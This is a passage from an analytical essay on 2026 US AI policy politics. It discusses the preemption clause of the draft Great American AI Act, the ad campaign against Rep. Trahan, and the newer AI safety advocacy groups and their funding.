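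| Colorado SB 189 | Milder replacement for a law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly suspended |
| Idaho's chatbot law and similar ones | Child safety | Unclear |
| General consumer and civil rights laws | Conduct by any business | Kept |

It is unclear whether chatbot laws would be preempted, because courts consider a law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of certain meat, while a federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated slaughterhouse operations. Similarly, if a state banned companies from offering chatbots that encourage self-harm, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the state was regulating development. Bullock adds that no earlier preemption law uses the phrase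 "specifically regulating", so judges would have little to guide them.

### Two supporters of the federal rules who disagree about the price

Leicht writes that the draft's safety gains "would unmistakably be real". He thinks the draft would make the most ambitious state rules national and easier to enforce. He accepts that there were reasons to hesitate, including the strength of the state laws and the possibility of a better deal, but he complains that the leading safety groups dismissed the draft without weighing what it offered.

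Bullock agrees with him about the offer and calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules, which is harder for states. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Under the draft, the department could set a minimum standard for such documents.

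The same advantage applies to audits. Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. CAISI could require auditors to be independent of the industry and revoke the licenses of any that were not. Bullock also wants the federal government to start building expertise now, because it cannot assemble a competent regulator within days of an emergency. He admits that all this depends on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has seemed skeptical about AI safety.

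Even so, Bullock concludes that the draft as written would do more harm than good. He worries less about existing state laws than about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the dangers may be greater and harder to deny. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has. If Congress adopted the draft and then did nothing for years, a framework designed for the models of 2026 might still govern much more powerful ones.

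The three-year limit only partly resolves this. The audits and the preemption expire together, so Congress would face the same trade again when they do. Companies that wanted to keep state laws suspended could offer to renew the audits, and safety groups would have to decide whether to accept.

Bullock would support a version that overrode only the three frontier laws. He predicts that most of the AI safety community, and probably child-safety advocates too, would then support the bill or stay neutral. If he is right, the alliance that defeated the moratorium is less of an obstacle than Leicht thinks, and the sponsors could have removed much of the opposition by rewriting one section.

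### What the opponents objected to

The opponents' own statements give Bullock some support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for taking loss of control seriously but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He was objecting to how much state law the draft would preempt for the protection it offers, and a narrower bill might meet that objection. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a ceiling, by which he meant that states could no longer add protections when new harms appeared. He too said that Congress had many ways to pass safeguards without overriding state protections.

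On June 16, 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In their letter, which MacKenzie quotes at length in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, the legislators warned that companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover. They also claimed that the draft would not replace the state protections with a federal framework. That claim is wrong about the three frontier laws but largely right about the laws on training data and bias.

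The even party split shows that the opposition reached well beyond the left, but it was not entirely spontaneous. The letter's two lead signers worked on it with Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office.

Much of the campaign began before the text was public. In May, Tech Oversight (2026) called the coming bill "a MAGA-blessed AI deal" and urged Trahan to leave the negotiations. Americans for Responsible Innovation and several allies started a petition that month, and more than forty civil society groups wrote to her. They knew she was willing to preempt state laws because she had said so. But they came out against the bill before the public could see the audits and other rules it offered in return, which is consistent with Leicht's view that they had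 already decided to wait.

Rep. Lori Trahan argued in a Boston Globe op-ed, as summarized by her office, that every day without a federal standard put the country further behind. She said the federal government would govern how companies build models, while the states would govern how people use them.

Safety groups and state politicians opposed the draft, but the safety groups' support would not have been enough to pass it, because others had objections too. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked parts of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft fell short of what the moment required.

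### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation paid for two ads in Trahan's district and announced them on June 1, three days before the draft came out. MacKenzie, in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, names the ads, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", but not the donors. The ads asked people to call Trahan and sign a petition, so they were lobbying ads rather than election ads. Keller, in *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, describes the campaign as a six-figure purchase.

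"Protect Our Rights" begins with footage of 1960s civil rights marches. It then warns that AI may discriminate against people at work, says "AI oligarchs" want to roll back civil rights, and accuses Trahan of taking their side. In the other ad, the hymn plays over headlines about a boy's suicide, a chatbot that hinted a child should kill his parents, and another that may have advised a school gunman. The ad ends by asking viewers to tell Trahan not to block state safeguards.

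Keller called the ads "character assassination". His description largely matches Leicht's, although Leicht also mentions pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Neither describes anything in the ads about audits or catastrophic risk, even though the sponsor was the best-known AI safety group in Washington.

The chatbot ad has some basis, because courts might apply the preemption to laws that protect children from chatbots. The civil rights ad is more misleading, because the draft keeps general laws against discrimination. An employer who used a biased AI system to reject Black applicants would still be breaking the law. Carson conceded in his op-ed that the draft preserved many state rules. It would probably suspend Colorado's law, but that is much less than rolling back civil rights.

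### Did the ads frighten other legislators?

Leicht wonders how many co-sponsors the campaign "scared away", but the first evidence suggests it did not have that effect. Three days after the ads were announced, two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, were named as joining a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). In it, Franklin said he looked forward to introducing the bill, while Peters, more cautiously, said he wanted to hear from the people affected.

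Trahan also remained active on the subject. Later in June, Keller reports, she endorsed strict transparency rules for frontier labs, using an approach Carson had helped develop. She had only token opposition for reelection, so she was unlikely to lose her seat because of the ads. A member in a close race might have reacted differently.

No legislator seems to have said publicly that the ads changed their mind. This is weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because a legislator who quietly decided not to join would have no reason to announce it. Democrats also had other reasons to stay away, including the activists' letters and senior colleagues' preference for waiting.

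A better test would compare Democrats' support for AI safety bills that override state laws with their support for bills that do not. If they avoid only the first kind, the campaign may have taught them to leave state laws alone, as the safety groups intended. Supporting Leicht's broader fear would require evidence that members are avoiding frontier safety altogether.

The ads do not seem to have kept all members of Congress away from the issue. On July 23, House members of both parties introduced the Frontier Act, a separate bill based on the larger draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here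 are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

### Whether the terms have improved

The best evidence for waiting comes from before June. The ten-year moratorium offered almost nothing in return for state laws. Less than a year after its defeat, Obernolte, who had supported it, was offering its opponents a much better deal that combined federal audits with a three-year pause on a narrower group of state laws.

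Patience was one cause, but officials also became more willing to regulate because AI had become more dangerous. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and Trahan cited the same announcement as her reason for supporting a bill. If the next improvement in Washington also depends on a frightening event, waiting for it is a risky plan for people who want to prevent such events.

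The record since June is mixed. The draft has not become law, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* had already reported that many observers did not expect it to leave committee. If the Frontier Act provides the audits without overriding state laws, it is better for the safety groups than the draft, but it loses one of the draft's attractions for Republicans. Houchin, for instance, had praised the draft for replacing "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Anthropic's leaked bill in October also included preemption, so companies had not given up on it.

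The White House has meanwhile obtained safety promises from AI companies without going through Congress. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, following voluntary commitments that companies made to President Trump in September. If Congress had passed the draft in June, the first compulsory audits would not have been due until June 2027. The companies promised audits sooner, and state laws stay in force. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face a fine of $1 million a day, and the next president could abandon the agreement.

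Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, and the audits it requires begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, federal audits would have begun at about the same time. So waiting has not yet delayed compulsory audits much, although the country may end up with weaker ones.

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on how the draft compares with the present state laws. If someone thinks the draft would have been an improvement, and that a later bill might bring twice the improvement, waiting is worthwhile if the later bill has more than a one-in-two chance of passing, ignoring any harm done while waiting. The chance would have to be higher if the delay were long or a serious accident happened before the bill passed. Bullock rejects the draft as written without this calculation, because he thinks it would have made things worse.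 But he thinks the critics should have been trying to fix it, and calls doing nothing indefinitely "no longer a defensible course of action."

### What a Democratic Congress can change

In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's as the basis for a federal law. That framework might be stricter and concede less on preemption. Democrats did win the House, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democratic committee leaders can then start from their own text, which is roughly what the groups that opposed Trahan's bill hoped for.

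President Trump would still have to sign a federal safety law, and he remains in office until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. With the 258 House seats that NBC projected, Democrats would need 32 Republicans if every member voted. In the Senate, they will probably need Republican votes even to reach 60.

A strict bill that leaves every state law in place is therefore easier to get through the House than to enact. Trump's administration has become more interested in safety since Mythos, so he might sign such a bill, but he would be giving up the preemption he has wanted for a year. Bullock's version would give him some preemption by overriding only the three frontier laws. It also comes close to meeting Steinhauser's condition that a federal law protect as much as it preempts.

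## Whether new groups can be built before the money arrives

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and whoever drafts its first AI bill will mostly hear from groups that already exist. Leicht wanted organizations with different politics to be ready by then, and for the presidential primaries that follow. Several such groups have formed, some before he wrote *The Flood*, but most of the new money that outsiders can trace belongs to groups run by Democrats.

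### The groups outside Public First

Guardrails Alliance launched on June 18, 2026 with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Little of that seems to have been cash held by its super PAC, which reported having less than $400,000 a few weeks later. By mid-October the super PAC and its 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million, Curi reported. The group's donors include employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to the camps in AI politics.

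Tomorrow Together began in September, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). One of its two founders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

Brendan Steinhauser started an older group, the Alliance for Secure AI, in June 2025, after a career as a political strategist. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, he was an early organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years. His group fought the moratorium on state AI laws and criticized OpenAI for sending subpoenas to safety nonprofits. It also runs JobLoss.ai, a website that tracks job cuts for which employers cited AI.

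| Group | Started | Leaders | Politics | Known money | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI | June 2025 | Brendan Steinhauser | Led by a conservative | Not public | Ads, campaigns against preemption, JobLoss.ai |
| Humans First | Early 2026, conservative since April | Amy Kremer | Pro-Trump populist | Not public | Letter to Trump from more than 60 allies |
| Alliance for a Better Future | March 2026 | Janet Kelly | Socially conservative | Planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 | About $2 million for Republican Senate candidates, who lost |
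| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | Shaunna Thomas | Left-leaning populist | $11.7 million raised by mid-October | Opposed five candidates in November, who all lost |
| Tomorrow Together | September 2026 | Rob Flaherty, Karthik Ganapathy | Democratic | $6.5 million spent on the midterms | Opposed six Republicans, who all lost |

Axios reported that Anthropic had given Public First Action only its first $20 million when the group announced its $80 million total in June, so the company's second $20 million came later. The second gift was roughly as large as everything Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are known to have raised or spent.

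### Which of them widen the field

Humans First and the Alliance for Secure AI come closest to what Leicht asked for, because their leaders have long histories on the right. In May, more than 60 Trump allies signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of powerful models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Trump's executive order the next month set up only a voluntary framework, but few of these people would have signed a letter from Public First.

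The two groups have some ties to each other and to older safety organizations. The Decoder lists Steinhauser among the signers, along with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

Alliance for a Better Future is harder to classify. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), its founding members include the Heritage Foundation and several family-policy groups. At the launch, Kelly accused tech companies of trying to escape regulation while "eliminating state protections". In its release, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the group promised safeguards for children and workers. By November, however, it had run an ad in Kansas praising AI, and Gage counted it as a pro-AI ally of Leading the Future.

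These descriptions may both be accurate, because a conservative group can want rules that protect children and still oppose the rules Democrats would write. In Kansas, this led the group to support Senator Roger Marshall while Tomorrow Together spent money to defeat him, though both groups had promised AI safeguards. Leicht says he would welcome fights between safety groups, but he means arguments about policy, and this fight was mostly about which party should hold the seat.

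Gage places Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together in a different camp from Public First. Public First wants both parties to support binding rules for the labs because advanced AI could be catastrophic. The two newer groups care more about who controls AI, and they want Democrats to be the party that confronts the industry. Their approach gives donors a new strategy, but it appeals to much the same politicians as the left-of-center coalition that Leicht considers overrepresented. It may not suit every left-wing populist, since some would refuse help from a group that takes money from lab employees.

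Meanwhile, the largest network has been expanding to the right on its own. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The project began with more than $7 million in ads featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. Neither Humans First nor the Alliance for Secure AI is known to have spent close to that. A Republican who wants help on AI therefore has more groups to turn to than in 2025, but most of the money still comes from one network.

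Other camps are less well represented. Leicht suggests a group that favors strict national security rules for the most capable models and free markets for everything else. Gage's guide lists only three camps with super PAC money in 2026: the industry's allies, Public First and its partners, and the populists. None of them takes that position. Such a group could work on bills without spending on elections, but it would have no money to help a politician who adopted its ideas.

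Labor has no comparable AI safety group of its own, although two unions fund Guardrails Alliance. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to support the AI industry despite the predicted job losses. Construction unions, for instance, get work building data centers. Arria (2026) writes in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some union leaders who have embraced AI face resistance from their members.

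### How quickly a group can earn trust

Leicht warned that new groups need time to build a reputation in Washington, but the fall campaign showed that they can buy ads much sooner. Tomorrow Together was attacking six Republicans within about two months of its launch, and Guardrails Alliance made its first general-election purchases in October.

All ten candidates the groups targeted lost. Gage counts eleven successes out of eleven because both groups opposed Ohio's Jon Husted. But nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that nobody can easily separate the groups' influence from the national swing. In Husted's race, the crypto industry also spent far more than the groups did.

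The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a House Democrat from Los Angeles, is the more interesting case because a swing against Republicans cannot explain it. Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that Leading the Future supported Gomez and that his opponent was a democratic socialist. A swing to the left might therefore explain his defeat. Curi also reported that some Democrats objected that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who care less about regulation.

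These attacks may help the groups with Democratic offices and hurt them with Republican ones. A Republican senator has little reason to take advice from people who helped remove two colleagues. When Curi asked about the safety side's spending, Leading the Future similarly said that an AI law would need 60 Senate votes and therefore a broad coalition. It had an interest in discouraging attacks on its candidates, but Leicht also bases part of his case on the 60-vote requirement.

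A new group may be able to save time by relying on its leaders' reputations. Public First was less than a year old when Leicht treated it as part of the establishment, largely because of its well-connected founders and Anthropic's money. Among the leaders of the newer groups, Flaherty is known to Democratic campaign staff and Kremer to Trump's supporters. They can get meetings with people who already trust them, but they will find it much harder to reach the moderates and committee staff who would write a compromise.

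### Scarce operatives and control by funders

In October, Anthropic announced a "presidential engagement" program to advise 2028 candidates of both parties on AI and began looking for someone to lead it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*). This is very close to the early work Leicht wanted independent groups to do. Candidates can get the same briefing from Anthropic without waiting for a new group, but the advice comes from a company they might have to regulate. Anthropic can also probably pay more than a small nonprofit, so its program may make experienced operatives harder for new groups to hire.

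Humans First is the best test of whether funders can give up control, because it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, part of the established safety movement. The Center's early funding came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes a March meeting in a New York church hall, where a Bannon associate joined an organizer from the left-wing climate group Sunrise. A month later, Humans First gave up on being bipartisan and relaunched as a conservative organization under Kremer, who helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021.

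Kremer said the original idea failed because left and right "operate in completely different ways". That supports Leicht's view that each political camp needs its own group. The founders also accepted the drawback he describes when they handed the project to someone whose politics most effective altruists probably dislike.

Opponents found the connection anyway. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, called the group a regulatory program repackaged for the right, writing that "you can change the wrapper on a product". Kremer replied that the group was independent before she joined, that Moskovitz had not funded the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that she had taken none of his money. Even if she is right on every point, she had to spend part of her first big publicity push explaining where her group came from.

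Leicht hopes that real disagreement between groups will make the octopus picture less convincing. In this case, a new leader, new allies and a new program did not prevent the accusation. They may have limited the damage, since Bannon and dozens of others signed the letter despite the group's origins. A conservative group with no history in the safety movement would face less suspicion, but donations from lab employees would give critics a new link to find.

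The donors may want less control than Leicht expects. Donors told Curi they were motivated less by party or specific policies than by fear that industry spending would silence candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto fund manager active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to both Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risk seriously. Donors like Eliosoff do not need a group that shares all their opinions. However, Leicht is mainly concerned about people who, unlike the donors Curi spoke to, have not yet found somewhere to give.

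### Donors who skip the groups, and people who want their money

A rich employee can also approach the other party without a new organization. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found in federal filings that Michelle Valentine, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, started donating to Republicans in April and gave the legal maximum more than half a dozen times that month. The couple bought a house in Washington and have privately described themselves as allies of the Republican Party.

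Shultz doubts that this is a matter of conviction. Brown's earlier federal donations were $35 to Bernie Sanders, $250 to a Democrat in Virginia and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn in Oregon. Valentine began giving while Anthropic was fighting the Trump administration in court. Personal donations may gain access quickly, but a donor with no record in a party meets the same suspicion as a new group.

Little public evidence has emerged that grifters are exploiting lab employees, though Leicht's warning is reasonable. The 2026 results have made it harder to tell a good organization from a lucky one, since almost anyone who opposed vulnerable Republicans can now advertise a perfect record. Donors also cannot count on the Federal Election Commission to catch fraud. Four of its six seats are vacant, Shultz notes, and most enforcement actions need four votes. A cautious donor could ask a new group for its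 budget, its polling, and the names of politicians who changed their position after talking to it.

### What can be ready for 2027 and 2028

Leicht expected Congress to have its best chance of passing an AI law in early 2027. A group founded now would still be hiring then. Most lab employees cannot sell the bulk of their shares until the spring, so groups that wait for the employees' money will probably miss the first negotiations. In those negotiations, Congress will hear from the organizations in the table, from Public First and from the companies.

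The presidential primaries allow more time. The first votes are more than a year away, and Guardrails Alliance raised $11.7 million in about four months. In November, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together announced an initial $1.1 million research program on how to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Maddie Kriger, its chief program officer, said the group also wants to prepare for worse AI incidents in the coming year.

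Republican candidates have fewer groups to turn to. ABC News reports that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who many people expect to run for president again, has distanced himself from Trump's pro-industry position. Leicht wants a conservative group with tested messages and serious policy staff for candidates like him. Humans First and the Alliance for Secure AI have conservative messengers, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have the money and staff for a presidential campaign. One or two large gifts in early 2027 might do more for conservative groups than for any other part of the field.

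### Lessons from the climate bill of 2009

More groups in Washington may not be enough to pass a law. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol studied a well-funded campaign that failed. Large environmental groups and companies such as General Electric had formed a coalition to negotiate a climate bill that would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit them. The House passed a version by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up a year later without a vote.

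Skocpol argued that the coalition had bargained skillfully with insiders and neglected everyone else. Its leaders expected business support to win over a few Republicans. But conservative activists and media had turned Republican voters against climate laws, and a Republican senator who cooperated risked losing a primary. The advocates had polls and national advertising, but few local organizations that could pressure undecided senators. Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign for the health care law that passed in the same Congress. Unions and community groups had built that campaign with branches across the country.

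Part of this supports Leicht, because the climate coalition was one large group of insiders with one plan, and little remained when the plan failed. But if he founded ten more groups of policy experts and former campaign staff, they would have the weakness that Skocpol identified. Her study also points to a risk for Tomorrow Together. Flaherty told the Associated Press that Democrats now have the advantage on AI, and his group is working to keep it. If AI becomes a Democratic cause, Republican senators may find it as dangerous to support a safety law as it was to support a climate law in 2010.

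The comparison has limits. Skocpol explained one defeat partly by contrasting it with one victory, and the bills differed in many other ways. Health care was President Obama's first priority, while the climate bill came up in the Senate after that exhausting fight, during a weak economy, and would have hurt coal states with Democratic senators. AI regulation is also popular with Republican voters, at least for now.

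### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Leicht's plan allows for groups that want to pause AI development. These groups might help moderates by making moderate demands look reasonable, or hurt them by discrediting the whole cause. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, participants read about activists for animal rights or climate action. Those who also read about a radical faction supported the moderate one more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison.

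The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical demands. A group that lobbies politely for an AI pause has a radical demand but ordinary tactics, so the experiments give no reason to expect it would make Public First look moderate. Leicht's groups would differ mainly in what they want and whom they talk to.

The experiments also measured what people thought immediately after reading a description. No opponents told participants that the two factions were secretly the same, which is what critics say about AI safety groups. A senator deciding whether to meet a group also has more to lose from a bad association than someone filling in a survey.

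### Members instead of donors

Other advocates think the movement lacks members much more than it lacks organizations. Transformer's article on the need for "normies" argues that safety advocates relied on long blog posts, private meetings and money because these worked on the people they wanted to reach. Members of the public are now starting to act out of a sense of unfairness, and advocates may have to give up some control of their message to work with them. Leicht similarly asks funders to give up some control for the sake of good operatives.

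Members make a group more credible. Critics can dismiss a group with three rich donors as a front more easily than one with 500 people in a district who pay dues and attend meetings. Members also remain when a donor loses interest or a company's share price falls. And they can remind a wavering legislator that local voters care, which is what Skocpol found missing in 2010.

New groups would have plenty of potential members. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centers were at least a major influence on their vote. QuitGPT, which began as a boycott of ChatGPT, says it has gathered more than 50 grassroots organizations, including Indivisible and Sunrise, to ask politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money (QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* names them). Writers on the left want to go further, and Common Dreams' *Wanted* (2026) calls for an organized popular movement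 against "AI oligarchs".

These campaigns also illustrate why Leicht has opposed a mass movement. QuitGPT's complaints about Leading the Future include surveillance, job losses, data centers and legal immunity for AI companies. Only the last has much to do with rules for frontier models. Most of the existing organizations in QuitGPT's coalition work mainly on other causes and could lose interest in AI once Leading the Future stops spending. Humans First was bipartisan only briefly, which suggests that members from the left and right may not stay in one organization for long.

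A group can have both donors and members. Lab employees could pay for organizers in Ohio or Arizona instead of more staff in Washington, and a conservative group could recruit through churches and a progressive one through unions. Building membership this way would take years, so it would help little with an AI bill in 2027, though it might help somewhat with the primaries. The donors would also have to accept the members' priorities. People who join because of a data center or a layoff will expect the group to campaign on those issues, even if the employee paying the organizer got involved out of fear of human extinction.
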